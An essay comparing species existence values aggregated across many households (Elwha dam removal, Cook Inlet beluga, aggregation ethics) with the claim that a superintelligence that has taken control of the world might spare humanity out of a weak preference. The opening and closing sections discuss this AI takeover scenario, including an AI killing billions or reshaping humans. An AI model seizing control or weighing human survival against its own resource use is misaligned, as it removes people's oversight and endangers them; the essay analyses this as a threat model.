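# Many small existence values compared with one powerful agent's weak preference

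## What is being compared, and why might it matter who holds the value?

Existence value is what a person would give up for a species to go on existing, apart from any use of it. Environmental economists use the idea to explain why people who will never see a rare fish may still want their government to protect it, and how small sums from many households can add up to more than the protection costs. Some writers on artificial intelligence apply a similar idea to humanity's survival. They imagine that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every task, has taken control of the world and cares only slightly about people. They argue that slight care might be enough for it to spare humanity, because doing so would take only a tiny share of its resources.

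Both cases involve a value that is small beside everything else the person or agent holding it wants, but they differ in how many hold it. The striped shiner, a small river fish, is rare in Wisconsin. *The total economic value of threatened, endangered and rare species* (Richardson and Loomis, 2009) collects American surveys of what households would pay for such animals, and the shiner comes near the bottom of its table. Wisconsin households would pay an average of $8.32 a year, in 2006 dollars, to avoid losing it. At that average, a million households would together pay $8.3 million a year. When humanity is under a superintelligence, only one agent holds the value, so there are no other holders' values to add to it or to make up for its absence if that agent lacks the preference.

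### The terms

Existence value entered economics in the 1960s, when John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, argued that the accounts of the time for a dam or a mine left out the loss to people who cared that the place stayed wild. Ann Bartuska, introducing a later republication of Krutilla (1967), gives the example of somebody 2,000 miles away who values just knowing that public lands exist in their natural state. A person can also value a species for its use, as an angler values salmon, and a single survey figure then mixes the two values. This is less of a problem for an obscure minnow that people have little use for.

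Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to obtain something, usually in money. A household that would accept a $10 tax to save a salmon run, but not an $11 one, has a willingness to pay of $10. EPA (2024), the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance on economic analysis, prefers this measure of benefits on the ground that it takes full account of how individuals trade wealth against other things. The survival of a species has no market price, so economists mostly rely on surveys. Wallmo, in *Threatened and Endangered Species Valuation*, a review for the US National Marine Fisheries Service, counts value estimates for more than forty species, most from studies that place respondents in a hypothetical market. Farm Progress (2019) describes one such survey, on Oregon Coast coho salmon. Respondents chose between conservation scenarios that would cost their household $10 to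 $350 a year and a status quo that would cost nothing. The researchers then multiplied the average willingness to pay by the number of households in the Pacific Northwest.

The shiner's $8.32 is at the low end of such results. For eight threatened marine species, *Public Willingness to Pay* gives figures from $40 per household for Puget Sound Chinook salmon to $73 for the North Pacific right whale, based on data from 8,476 US households. All of these figures are answers to hypothetical questions, and nobody collected the money.

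A public good is a good that one person's enjoyment does not use up and that nobody can be excluded from. The shiner's survival is a public good because one household's satisfaction in it leaves no less for others, and a household that gave nothing can't be kept from enjoying it. Households can therefore free-ride, which means leaving others to pay for a public good they also value. For example, a household is free-riding if it would gladly give $8 for the fish but gives nothing because it expects a million others to pay.

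Opportunity cost is the value of the best thing one forgoes by using a resource; water left in a river for fish cannot irrigate a field. This matters for the AI case because even a trivial use of resources has an opportunity cost. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need some 800 gigawatts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares grant that this is very little for an entity that can harvest stars in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the companion website to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But they argue that the entity would still not give humans that power unless it cared more about keeping them alive than about anything else it could do with 800 gigawatts.

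A dominant agent is so powerful that no other agent can force it to pay, stop it or outvote it. A king who owned the only forest where a species of deer lived, and who answered to no court or parliament, would be dominant with respect to that species. The superintelligence in these arguments is dominant with respect to everybody.

Cost share is the cost of preserving something divided by the total resources of the agent who would pay. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky gives the example of $77 out of businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, or about one part in 2.2 billion. He chose that sum because Earth catches roughly the same fraction of the Sun's light.

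A weak preference is one that its holder acts on only when doing so means giving up very little else it wants. (Economists also use the term for a different idea, the relation "at least as good as".) A driver who will steer round a frog on an empty road, but will not brake for it in traffic, has a weak preference for the frog's survival. This definition assumes that the holder will act when the sacrifice is small enough, which isn't guaranteed. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay on how many people would die if AIs seized power, pointed out that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents does not spend one per cent of the fruit budget on apples, but just buys peaches. The essay's author replied that by slight caring he meant something stronger, a readiness to put a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources towards the aim. A weak preference helps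 humanity only if it is of this stronger kind.

### The analogy and the doubt

Elon Musk gave the popular version of the argument on television in April 2023, while announcing an AI project he called TruthGPT. He said that humanity could decide to hunt down all the chimpanzees but doesn't. "We're actually glad that they exist, and we aspire to protect their habitats," he said, as quoted in Man of Many. He concluded that an AI built to value understanding the universe would be less likely to threaten humanity (UnHerd, 2023).

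Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a more careful version of this argument in a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guesses that killing everybody would gain a powerful AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Most humans and human societies, he says, would spend much more than a trillionth of their resources on aims such as preserving the environment, helping aliens and respecting gods who they are fairly sure do not exist. For humanity as a whole, a trillionth is about $100 a year. Even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh such a small gain, so the argument depends on whether the AI would have one. Christiano thinks that minds acquire their preferences messily, and he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI would not care at all about the civilisation that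 made it. He is still not optimistic, and puts the chance of billions of deaths in an AI takeover nearer to 50% than to 99%.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that, since preservation became a prominent concern, the species under pressure have been those that take substantial resources of one kind or another to preserve, and that people can find it hard to notice the harm they do or to coordinate a rescue. If that is right, recent extinctions are due more to the resources required and to disorganisation than to indifference, and a superintelligence should be less hindered by both.

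Yudkowsky and Soares usually reply that an agent won't do something just because it takes few resources. Almost nobody keeps a pile of forty-one stones at home, though it would take little effort, and very few people give the nearest anthill enough sugar to keep it in surplus. This is correct, and Christiano can accept all of it, since his argument is about what the AI would want. Another doubt bears more directly on the comparison with species. People do pay to protect animals they will never meet, and this doubt is about how that comes to happen.

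Much of what humans preserve survives because there are so many people that some of them value it. Soares notes that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the automobile, and that the remaining horses are there because some humans enjoy having them. In a population of millions, those people can keep horses around even if others would not miss them. If there were only one agent, the horses' survival would depend on whether that agent happened to enjoy having them.

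The same point applies to Christiano's $100. A single enthusiast could supply that sum for the whole species, so humanity's spending it on some aim reveals little about any one mind. He also claims that most individuals would spend more than a trillionth, and the survey results support him: for a household with an income of $60,000, $8.32 is about one part in 7,000. But $8.32 is an average, and many households may be willing to pay nothing. That doesn't matter for the fish, because the other households make up the total, but if a single agent is in charge, humanity's survival depends on whether that agent resembles the households that would pay or the ones that wouldn't.

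Many small existence values also depend on institutions that collect money from the people who hold them. The surveys in Richardson and Loomis's table use annual taxes, trust funds and electricity bills, and without some such channel a household's regard for a fish pays for nothing. Law can also bind households that would rather leave the bill to others. A dominant agent is by definition beyond the reach of these institutions and laws. A sole owner has nobody to free-ride on, so law isn't needed to prevent that. But law also holds people to protection when they would prefer to use the land for something else, and no one could do that to a dominant agent.

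### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Writers on both species and AI shift between asking whether the total value exceeds the cost, whether anyone will act on that value, and whether acting would be right. A good answer to one of these questions can be mistaken for an answer to another.

For a species, we add up the existence values that people hold and check whether the total exceeds the cost. Economists call the exact test the Samuelson condition, under which the supply of a public good is efficient when its holders' marginal valuations sum to its marginal cost. With a lone agent, the sum has only one term, so we compare that agent's valuation directly with the opportunity cost.

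A large total value does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. Pannell Discussions' *What is a threatened species worth?* observes that the thought of extinction horrifies most people to some extent, yet efforts to improve the status of threatened species do poorly, partly because they lack funds. *Existence value and the extermination race* treats existence value as a public good in a game between strategic players, and finds that once the value rises above a certain level, the players may have reason to exterminate a species instead of safeguarding it. That result requires more than one player. With a single dominant agent, the first two questions nearly merge, because if the agent ranks human survival above whatever else the resources would bring, it is hard to see what would hold it back apart from error or neglect. The single-agent case is therefore simpler than the case of many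 holders, but it leaves no recourse if the agent decides against survival.

Whether it would be right to act is separate from both questions. Willingness to pay measures what people want, and people want some species gone. Yudkowsky and Soares mention on another page of their site, *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, that malaria-carrying mosquitoes kill half a million children a year. A survey might well find that households would pay to be rid of those mosquitoes, and someone could still object to wiping them out. Likewise, a superintelligence might correctly conclude that, by its own values, human survival was not worth the energy, and this would not justify the deaths. Christiano and Soares are predicting what an AI would do, so their dispute falls almost entirely under the second question.

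In both cases the sum also leaves out the party with the most at stake. A striped shiner can't answer a survey, so the fish counts only to the extent that households value its existence. People under a dominant agent could say exactly what they wanted, and they would give all they had to stay alive. But willingness to pay depends on having something to pay with, and the agent could simply take anything they had, so their preferences would not affect the sum.

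The omission affects what the preserved creatures get, as well as whether they survive. Soares replied to Christiano that humans who decided to preserve the environment might well change it deeply, for instance to end the suffering of wild animals, and that an AI that treated people the same way would end up with a facsimile of humanity. The website gives the example of screwworm flies, whose larvae eat living flesh. People with sufficient technology might keep the flies but change how the larvae feed. An AI with comparable tastes might keep humans but remove music or loneliness, and humans, like the flies, would have no say in the change.

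## How do a few dollars per household add up to enough to save a species?

A river full of salmon is a public good, so if a million households value the fish, the sum of all million valuations should be compared with the cost of keeping them there. A loaf of bread, by contrast, can be eaten by only one household, so a baker deciding whether to make one more needs only one customer who values it at more than it costs to bake.

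### The Samuelson condition

The American economist Paul Samuelson set out the condition in 1954. Suppose people care about two things: money for ordinary spending, and the number of miles of a river that are open to salmon. Person i's marginal rate of substitution, MRSᵢ, is that person's willingness to pay for one more mile. The marginal rate of transformation, MRT, is the money that society has to give up to open the mile, which is its marginal cost. If n people value the river, the supply of open miles is efficient when

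MRS₁ + MRS₂ + … + MRSₙ = MRT.

"Efficient" here means that no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Suppose three people value the next mile at $5, $3 and $2, and opening it costs $8. None of them would pay for it alone, but together they value it at $10. If they pay $4, $2.40 and $1.60, they cover the cost and each pays less than the mile is worth to them, so stopping before that mile was inefficient. If the mile costs $12 instead, leaving it closed saves $12. Compensating the three for going without it takes only $10, and the other $2 can make them better off. There is no such gain left only when the valuations add up to exactly the cost.

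For bread the condition is MRSᵢ = MRT for each person, because each loaf has to be worth its cost to the one household that eats it. To get the total demand for bread, economists add the loaves that people would buy at each price, which means adding the demand curves horizontally. Everybody gets the same quantity of a public good, so for salmon they add what people would pay for that quantity, which means adding the curves vertically.

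The economist John Loomis, co-author of the table of species values that includes the striped shiner, uses a slightly stricter version. Loomis (2000), in *Vertically Summing Public Good Demand Curves*, multiplies the right-hand side by the marginal cost of public funds, MCF:

MRS₁ + MRS₂ + … + MRSₙ = MRT × MCF.

The MCF is what it costs society to raise one more dollar in tax. It is usually more than a dollar, because taxes discourage some work and trade. If it were $1.25, the three people would have to value the $8 mile at $10 or more in total, which they just do.

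Many decisions about species are all-or-nothing, such as whether to remove a dam. The test then compares everybody's total willingness to pay for the project with its full cost. If the project passes, its beneficiaries could cover the cost and still gain. The test doesn't require them to pay, however, and an equal tax on everybody might still leave some households worse off.

Samuelson's formula works for any number of people, so an economist applying it has to decide how many to include. Loomis asks whether to count the people living near the river, everyone in the country, or everyone in the world.

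### Removing the Elwha dams

Two dams on the Elwha River, on Washington State's Olympic Peninsula, kept salmon out of all but five miles of the river for most of the twentieth century. High Country News (1995) reported that the dams produced a small amount of power, all of it used by one pulp mill in Port Angeles. In 1992 Congress authorised the government to buy the dams and restore the river, according to the National Park Service's *History of the Elwha*.

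Loomis surveyed households to find out what removing both dams would be worth to them. He mailed a questionnaire to 900 households in Washington and 1,000 across the United States. Of the households the mail reached, 68% in the Washington sample and 55% in the national sample sent it back. He sampled Clallam County, where the dams stood, separately, and the response rate there was 77%. The main question asked whether people would vote to remove the two dams and restore the river and its fish if the resulting increase in federal taxes would cost their household a given amount each year for the next ten years. The amount varied between households.

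Each household gave only a yes or a no, so Loomis had to work out willingness to pay from the way the share of yes answers fell as X rose. Leaving out some questions about attitudes, his model is

Prob(yes) = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ), where z = β₀ + β₁X + β₂D.

D is the household's distance from the river in miles, and the data determine the three β coefficients. A household is equally likely to vote yes or no when z = 0. Solving that equation for X gives −(β₀ + β₂D)/β₁, the household's estimated willingness to pay.

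The original study, *Measuring the economic benefits of removing dams and restoring the Elwha River* (Loomis, 1996), found that households would pay an average of $59 a year in Clallam County, $73 in the rest of Washington and $68 in the rest of the country. The people nearest the dams would pay the least. *Elwha River Restoration Project* (Meyer, Lichtkoppler and colleagues, 1995), the economic analysis by a team from federal agencies and the Lower Elwha S'Klallam Tribe, reports that 52% of respondents in the county would pay at least a dollar, compared with 80% outside the state.

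Meyer and colleagues multiplied these averages by the number of households and got $1.3 million a year for the county, $137 million for the rest of Washington and $6.1 billion for the rest of the country. Their more cautious estimate, which assumes that everyone who didn't return the questionnaire would pay nothing, lowers the national figure to about $3.5 billion a year.

In the 2000 paper, Loomis used the same survey but let each household's value depend on its distance from the river. The total was $1,577 million nationally and $73.63 million for Washington. Dividing these by the household numbers implied by the 1995 totals (about 92 million nationally and 1.9 million in Washington) gives roughly $17 per household nationally and $39 in Washington. These averages are much lower than the earlier ones, and Loomis does not reconcile the two sets. The lower figures are safer to compare with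 the cost.

The National Park Service's *Elwha Restoration Project Update* puts the project's cost at about $308 million, plus or minus 15%, after a 2007 review. The park's spokesman later put it at $324.7 million in the Peninsula Daily News' *Elwha River dam removal project cost estimate shrinks*, up from a first estimate of $119 million in 1999. Removing the dams also meant losing their electricity, which Meyer and colleagues valued at $172 million over the life of the project. Using the $308 million estimate, the two costs total about $480 million, and the national total for a single year is more than three times that.

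*A Retrospective Benefit-Cost Analysis on the Elwha River Restoration Project* (Bellas and Kosnik, 2019) found that the project cost more than planned, and that its benefits to recreation and fisheries came later and were smaller than expected. The lost electricity cost less than expected. But most of the benefit in the 1995 analysis came from the survey, so the disappointing results for fishing and tourism reduce the total benefit only slightly.

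The survey seems to have played a smaller role in the decision to remove the dams than writing about the valuation implies. Such writing implies that the valuation was instrumental, as Gowan (2006) notes in *The role of ecosystem valuation in environmental decision making*. But Congress had already set the goal of full restoration in 1992, and in January 1994 the official Elwha Report recommended removing both dams, according to the National Park Service's *Timeline of the Elwha 1992 to Present*. Loomis's survey also dates from 1994. Removal began in September 2011.

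### Whose values enter the sum?

Washington's $73.63 million is less than 5% of the national total. If the state had decided alone and considered only its own residents, it would have ignored more than 95% of the benefit while weighing the full cost. Loomis describes this as a mismatch between the political jurisdiction (the level of government that decides) and the economic jurisdiction (everyone who benefits).

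He made the same comparison for five other wildlife programmes in the western United States, using data from three more surveys. The table gives his estimates of the share of national value that residents of the state or region hold. For two of the programmes, he fitted the effect of distance in two ways.

| Programme | Residents counted | How value falls with distance | Residents' share of national value | 90% confidence interval |
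|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elwha salmon | Washington | Linear | 4.6% | 2.3–24% |
| Mexican spotted owl | Arizona, Colorado, New Mexico, Utah | Linear | 16.0% | 4.3–38% |
| Mexican spotted owl | Same four states | Logarithmic | 13.5% | 4.4–100% |
| 62 threatened and endangered species | Same four states | Linear | 6.7% | 4.3–19% |
| 62 threatened and endangered species | Same four states | Logarithmic | 6.4% | 4.1–100% |
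| Wetlands | California | Logarithmic | 17.9% | 11.6–100% |
| Less contaminated water for birds | California | Logarithmic | 18.7% | 13.3–100% |
| California spotted owl | California | Linear | 17.4% | 15.8–20.3% |

On average, residents of a programme's home state hold 13% of its value. Even in California, the most populous state, residents hold less than a fifth of the value of the state's wildlife programmes. The figures for wetlands and contaminated water are less certain, because that survey covered only households in California and three other western states, and the value for everyone further east is an extrapolation.

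Residents' shares are small even though people care more about what is near them. Willingness to pay fell with distance in all seven of Loomis's regressions. It fell fastest for the Mexican spotted owl, which was worth very little to households more than 1,500 miles away. For most of the other programmes it fell gradually, and households 2,500 miles away were still willing to pay nearly 40% as much as local ones. Loomis also tested whether willingness to pay for the Elwha salmon dropped at the Washington state border, and found no significant change.

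If value per household falls only gently with distance, the larger number of households farther away easily outweighs the fall. In the 1995 totals, there were about 48 households elsewhere in the country for each one in Washington. If each placed only 40% as much value on the species as a Washington household did, their total would still be about 19 times Washington's.

The confidence intervals that reach 100% all come from models using the logarithm of distance. In a linear model, every extra mile reduces willingness to pay by the same amount, about one cent for the Elwha salmon and just over three cents for the Mexican spotted owl. In a logarithmic model, every doubling of distance reduces it by the same amount. For the owl this is about $12, so moving from 100 to 200 miles away makes as much difference as moving from 1,000 to 2,000. Much of the fall therefore happens close to home. Its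 steepness is very uncertain, and at the steep end of the range, willingness to pay falls to zero within a distance that includes few people outside the state, so residents would hold all of the value.

So for these programmes Loomis can't rule out that all the benefits are local. His central estimates still put most of the value outside the state, but they depend on the shape of a curve that he can't determine from his data, and he recommends more flexible models for future work. The Elwha result is firmer, because Washington's share is only 24% even at the top of the interval.

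The economic jurisdiction doesn't have to stop at the national border either. Loomis thinks people in Canada and Mexico may value these species considerably, though he did not survey them. The sum also measures the values of some people inside the border poorly. The Lower Elwha S'Klallam regard a place that lay under the dams' reservoirs as the site where the Creator made them, and they had a treaty right to the river's fish. Meyer and colleagues describe in a separate chapter how the dams had harmed the tribe, because they thought dollar measures of income missed too much of the harm. A household that wanted to keep the dams could only vote no, as a household that didn't care either way would.

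### The Cook Inlet beluga

A more recent study shows how much the result can depend on whom one counts. The Cook Inlet beluga whale lives only in the waters beside Anchorage, Alaska's largest city. Its population fell from about 1,300 in 1979 to around 331 in recent assessments. The 50-year federal recovery plan would cost an estimated $73 million in 2013 dollars.

Lew (2023), in *Aggregating Social Benefits of Endangered Species Protection*, used a 2013 survey of 4,200 Alaska households, with a response rate of 44%. Each respondent repeatedly chose among three options. One cost nothing and left the whale with a 25% risk of extinction by 2112. The other two reduced the risk and cost the household between $10 and $350, either once or every year for five or ten years.

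Lew analysed the answers with several statistical models. In the three he preferred, full recovery was worth between $221 and $409 to the average household, counting all its payments at their present value. Alaska had about 252,000 households, so the total depends on the model and on how many of them hold the average value:

- At $409 for every household, the total is $103 million.
- A model that corrects for the kind of people who tend to answer surveys gives $395 per household, or $99 million.
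- A model that corrects for respondents being better educated than Alaskans in general gives $221, or $56 million.
- If only about a third of households value the whale at $409 and the others at nothing, the total is $34 million.

Two of these totals are above the $73 million cost and two are below it. The last calculation counts only one third of households because that is the share of the sample whose answers Lew could use. It assigns zero to everyone else, including people who never replied and people who objected to the way the survey asked them to pay. This probably makes the total too low, since some of the people who didn't reply must care about whales. NOAA Fisheries, the federal agency that employs Lew, prefers the $395 estimate, which implies that recovery is worth more to Alaskans alone than it costs.

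The beluga is federally protected, however, so Lew also counted people in other states. He had no survey data for them and assumed that 99% of households outside Alaska would pay nothing, and that the remaining 1% would pay as much as the average Alaskan household. Both of the failing totals still passed $73 million once he added the eight nearest states. Starting from $34 million, this takes only about 94,000 households at $409 each.

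The 1% is an assumption, but it seems unlikely to be too high. National surveys have found that American households would pay an average of $65 to $90 a year for the recovery of other endangered whales. The beluga does not seem unusual either. Lew cites Moore and colleagues (2022), who found that benefits exceeded costs for 34 of 36 threatened and endangered American species, even under very restrictive assumptions.

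The total is the number of households multiplied by the average value per household, but the number of households can vary far more. For the Elwha, the averages run from about $17 to $73 across both of Loomis's calculations, a factor of four. Clallam County has about 22,000 households and the country about 92 million, a factor of more than 4,000. The county's $1.3 million a year adds up to $13 million over ten years, far less than the cost, and no plausible change to the value per household would make up the difference. Loomis quotes the economist V. Kerry Smith, who suspected that deciding how far the market extends probably matters more than refining the estimate of value per unit.

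Lew's data also affect how we should read the Elwha figures. His respondents' answers imply a discount rate of at least 428% a year, so they gave a payment due in a year less than a fifth of the weight of one due immediately. If Loomis's respondents thought the same way, a household that agreed to $68 a year for ten years was considering little more than the first payment, and multiplying its answer by ten would be a mistake. Ten payments of $73.63 million from Washington would cover the $308 million project twice over, but one would cover less than a quarter of it. A single payment from the whole country would cover the project five times.

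### Would people really pay?

As with the shiner, nobody collected this money, and the answers may be too high. When the Elwha study came out, the economist Jack Knetsch told High Country News that people often won't pay what they promise in surveys. Loomis conceded that this was generally true, but said the answers still showed that people put a positive value on the river. Richardson and Loomis also report that yes-or-no referendum questions, like the one about the Elwha, consistently produce higher figures than questions that let people name their own amount.

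If everybody claims twice what they would really pay, the total is twice what it should be, and the beluga's $103 million becomes $51 million, which is less than the cost. The Elwha has more room for error. Using the larger totals from 1995 and ten years of payments, Meyer and colleagues calculated that removing both dams would still be worth the cost if they counted the survey values at one cent on the dollar. With Loomis's lower total and a single year's payment, the $308 million project would be worth the cost as long as people would really pay about 20 cents for every dollar they promised.

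Exaggeration affects the comparison between places less. If every household in the country doubles its answer, Washington's share of the total stays at 4.6%. Loomis relies on this when he reports percentages instead of dollars. He cites studies in which people gave similar answers when asked again later, but people can consistently promise more than they would pay. His percentages are accurate only if people exaggerate by the same proportion at every distance. A household on the other side of the country might agree more readily to a tax it never expects to pay than a household in Port Angeles, where the dams were an active political issue. If so, residents' true share of the value is higher than the 13% Loomis found.

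## Does the sum justify protection, or only describe what people want?

Even if every household would pay what it promised in a survey, the total only measures how much people want a species to survive. Showing that a large total justifies protection takes a further argument, because protection usually requires somebody to give something up.

Suppose a government closes a tract of forest to save a rare owl, and the only cost is the loss of one logger's livelihood. He would need $500,000 to be as well off as before. Two million households each value the owl's survival at $3, for a total of $6 million.

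### The compensation argument

The households could pay the logger his $500,000 at 25 cents each, and each would still be $2.75 better off. The economic case for acting on the sum is that if the gainers could compensate the losers and still gain, the project could leave some people better off and nobody worse off. Economists name this test after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed versions of it in 1939.

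The closure passes the test as long as the gainers could compensate the logger, even if they keep their 25 cents and he stays out of work. One defence is that people who lose from one project will gain from others. That is reasonable for losses of a few dollars, but the logger would need about 167,000 other projects worth $3 each to him to make up for his loss.

The result also depends on income. If the two million households were poor and could spare only 20 cents each, the total would be $400,000 and the closure would fail, even though they might care about the owl just as much.

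The size of the logger's loss in the sum depends on who has the right to the forest. Carson, Flores and Meade (2001), in *Contingent Valuation*, explain that economists can measure a loss by what a person would pay to avoid it or by what he would accept in return for it, and that property rights determine which measure is correct. If the logger has a right to go on cutting, his loss is the $500,000 he would accept to stop. If the public owns the forest and may close it at will, his loss is what he would pay to keep it open, which might be $40,000 if his savings are modest. The poor households' $400,000 is less than his loss by the first measure and ten times his loss by the second.

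Somebody also has to decide whose gains and losses to include. *Rationality or Rationalism?* (2011), a critique of cost-benefit analysis, calls this a normative choice. Deciding what to treat as a cost or a benefit is also a normative choice.

Because of these assumptions, few philosophers think the test justifies a policy by itself. In *Rethinking Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Adler and Posner reject the traditional defence that governments should maximise the satisfaction of people's preferences, whatever those are. They still think that cost-benefit analysis, with suitable constraints, is a reasonable way to promote overall welfare and better than the alternatives. On that view, the $6 million is evidence that closing the forest would do more good than harm, and a government could reasonably want to know more about the logger before acting.

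### Should existence values count at all?

Carson and colleagues describe a choice between leasing land for a coal mine and turning it into a wildlife sanctuary that nobody may visit. Some people would put the sanctuary's benefit at zero because nobody would use it. Others think it has a benefit that money can't measure, so they would leave the decision to politicians or experts. Carson and colleagues would measure the benefit with a survey and count it.

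Carson and colleagues argue that, in economic theory, people's motives make essentially no difference to how much a thing is worth to them. If a household would give up $3 for the owl, then the owl is worth $3 to that household, whether the motive is curiosity, religion or a wish to feel virtuous. People can also value things they haven't experienced, as when someone who has never been to the Louvre wants its paintings to survive. Some critics dislike seeing small amounts add up to a huge total, but Carson and colleagues reply that the value of a public good is the sum of its value to everyone who enjoys it. That definition is correct, but it won't persuade someone who doubts that such a total is a good enough reason to put the logger out of work.

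In *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Posner and Sunstein (2017) argue that American agencies sometimes ignore moral values when they assess regulations, and that this is a mistake because people lose welfare when a policy damages something they care about morally. They think willingness to pay is the best measure of that loss, and that an agency that leaves it out may be acting arbitrarily and so breaking the law.

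The philosopher Mark Sagoff rejects this approach. His argument, as Keat summarises it, relies on a distinction between the preferences people have as consumers and the values they hold as citizens. Someone who buys a tent wants it for herself, but when she opposes logging in an ancient forest, she is judging what the country should do and may never expect to benefit. According to a review of Sagoff's *Price, Principle, and the Environment*, economists treat such judgements as preferences and define welfare as the satisfaction of preferences. Anyone who thinks the logging is wrong is therefore worse off by definition when it happens, and the analyst can put a price on the loss. In *The Economy of the Earth*, Sagoff denies that people must be better off in the state of affairs they prefer.

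Many existence values seem to be judgments about what is right rather than measures of personal benefit. They resemble a juror's vote to acquit, which is a judgment about the case. Asking the juror how much an acquittal would be worth to her wouldn't help the court. Similarly, if a household would pay $3 because it believes that wiping out a species is wrong, the case for protection depends on whether that belief is true. If it is, the number of households in the country doesn't change how wrong the extinction would be.

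But Sagoff's distinction doesn't settle what to do about the forest, because citizens also have views about what a country owes people whose jobs it abolishes. Sagoff says in *On the Economic Value of Ecosystem Services* that moral, aesthetic, cultural and spiritual arguments are enough to justify preserving the magnificent parts of nature. They may well be enough to show that the owl deserves protection, but it is harder to see how a legislature could use them to decide whether to close 5,000 acres or 50,000. A legislature that chooses without a survey still has to trade off protecting the owl against keeping loggers' jobs.

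### Can small gains outweigh one large loss?

Some philosophers object to adding up people's gains, even when each gain is real. T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which Bertram (2006) quotes in *Philosophers and the World Cup*. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has fallen on his arm, his hand is crushed, and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match with an hour left. His injury won't get worse if we wait.

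Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. In his theory, we have to be able to justify what we do to each person separately, so we compare Jones's complaint with each viewer's, one at a time. No viewer can say that missing fifteen minutes of football is as bad as an hour of electric shocks, and the viewers can't combine their complaints into a bigger one. Likewise, no household can say that losing $3 worth of satisfaction is as bad as losing a livelihood. If nobody compensates the logger, this reasoning favours keeping the forest open to logging.

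Bertram doubts that most people share Scanlon's reaction to the case. Scanlon was not confident about the theory behind it, and later said he had been "under no illusion" that he had solved the problem of aggregation (quoted in Zhang 2024, *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*).

In *Comparing Harms*, Alastair Norcross (1997) defends adding harms together. He argues that anyone who judges actions purely by their outcomes should accept that some number of mild headaches is worse than one death. Some number of mutilations is worse than one death, some larger number of lesser injuries is worse than those mutilations, and so on through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If "worse than" is transitive (if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C), enough headaches are worse than the death. Anyone who accepts transitivity but rejects this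 conclusion has to deny one of the steps. Denying the first step means saying that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe.

Norcross also thinks most people already accept such trades. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would almost certainly save many American lives each year, yet hardly anyone thinks the country is obliged to impose one. Without it, some people die so that everyone else can travel more conveniently. Drivers' choice to take the risk would not justify all of these deaths, because some of the victims are children or pedestrians, and others die from the extra pollution.

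In another article, *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) reaches the same conclusion by comparing risks. One death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, because five of them would be expected to die. For each person, running that risk seems better than having a moderate headache for a day. So one death is better than five million such headaches.

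The logger is an easier case for Norcross than Jones is, because it only requires comparing losses of money, while Jones's case requires weighing electric shocks against watching football. Several loggers who each lose ten years' wages are together worse off than one who loses his livelihood. A larger number who each lose a year's wages are together worse off again, and the comparisons can continue down to people who each lose $3. Norcross would add up welfare, not dollars, and losing $500,000 may matter more to one man than losing a total of $6 million matters to two million households. But he would have to accept that, for some number of households, their combined loss would outweigh the logger's.

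Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, argues that the main version of the argument relies on a false assumption and that the speed-limit comparison is dubious. Dorsey (2009), in *Headaches, Lives and Value*, defends a break in the ladder, arguing that a good life has a kind of value that no number of headaches can match. Such a break is harder to defend for a livelihood, since people often trade some job security for money.

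Alex Voorhoeve takes a middle view in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014). He allows claims to be added together only if they are strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. A claim is stronger the more a person stands to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. So preventing enough cases of paraplegia can take priority over saving a life, but preventing headaches cannot, however many there are.

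In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) proposes a test of which claims are strong enough to count against a stronger one. A person's claim counts if she may meet it instead of a stranger's stronger claim when she has as much concern for herself as morality permits. Someone facing paraplegia may use her only medicine on herself even if a stranger will die without it, so her claim counts, whereas someone facing a headache may not.

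By this test the households' claims probably don't count. A person who could save a stranger's livelihood by giving up $3 worth of satisfaction would struggle to justify refusing. But $3 is an average, and a few people may have far more at stake, such as a biologist who has spent her career on the owl or members of a tribe that holds the forest sacred. Their claims might count, and enough of them could outweigh the logger's. A government that followed Voorhoeve would therefore need to know how many people have strong claims, which can't be worked out from the total.

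Voorhoeve's view fits what many people say about such cases. He reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophers and philosophy students, in which 64% thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but that no number of headaches could. Only 4% thought that both could. The sample is far from representative, and *Balancing small against large burdens* (2018), his later article on public opinion, allows that this reaction might have an explanation that gives us reason to distrust it.

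The view also has an odd consequence. Suppose a doctor can save either a thousand people from paraplegia or a billion people from losing a finger, and that she should save the fingers. If she learns that she could instead save one person from death, the lost fingers may become too minor to count, and she should now prevent the paraplegia, even though that one person still dies. Voorhoeve replies that promises can work the same way. Someone who wants to keep his spare room empty may do so, but if he has promised it to a friend, he may no longer leave it empty, though he might still be permitted to give it to a refugee instead.

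Neither Scanlon's nor Voorhoeve's view fits the logger's case exactly. Voorhoeve discusses harms with natural causes, whereas here the government causes the harm. Households may also gain from many such programmes. If a household values 500 protected species at $3 each, a rule against all such protection would cost it $1,500. That is a more serious complaint than $3, but still a small one compared with losing a livelihood.

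Paying the logger would remove most of the disagreement. If he receives his $500,000, only the households give anything up, and each pays 25 cents for something it values at $3, so nobody can complain of a large loss. Whether he is actually paid makes no difference to the efficiency test, but for Scanlon and Voorhoeve it can decide the case.

### When only one agent holds the preference

A dominant agent's weak preference could explain why humanity survived, just as a king's love of hunting could explain why his forest still had deer. Neither preference shows that the arrangement is right. Villagers whose crops the deer eat would have the same grievance whether or not the king loved hunting.

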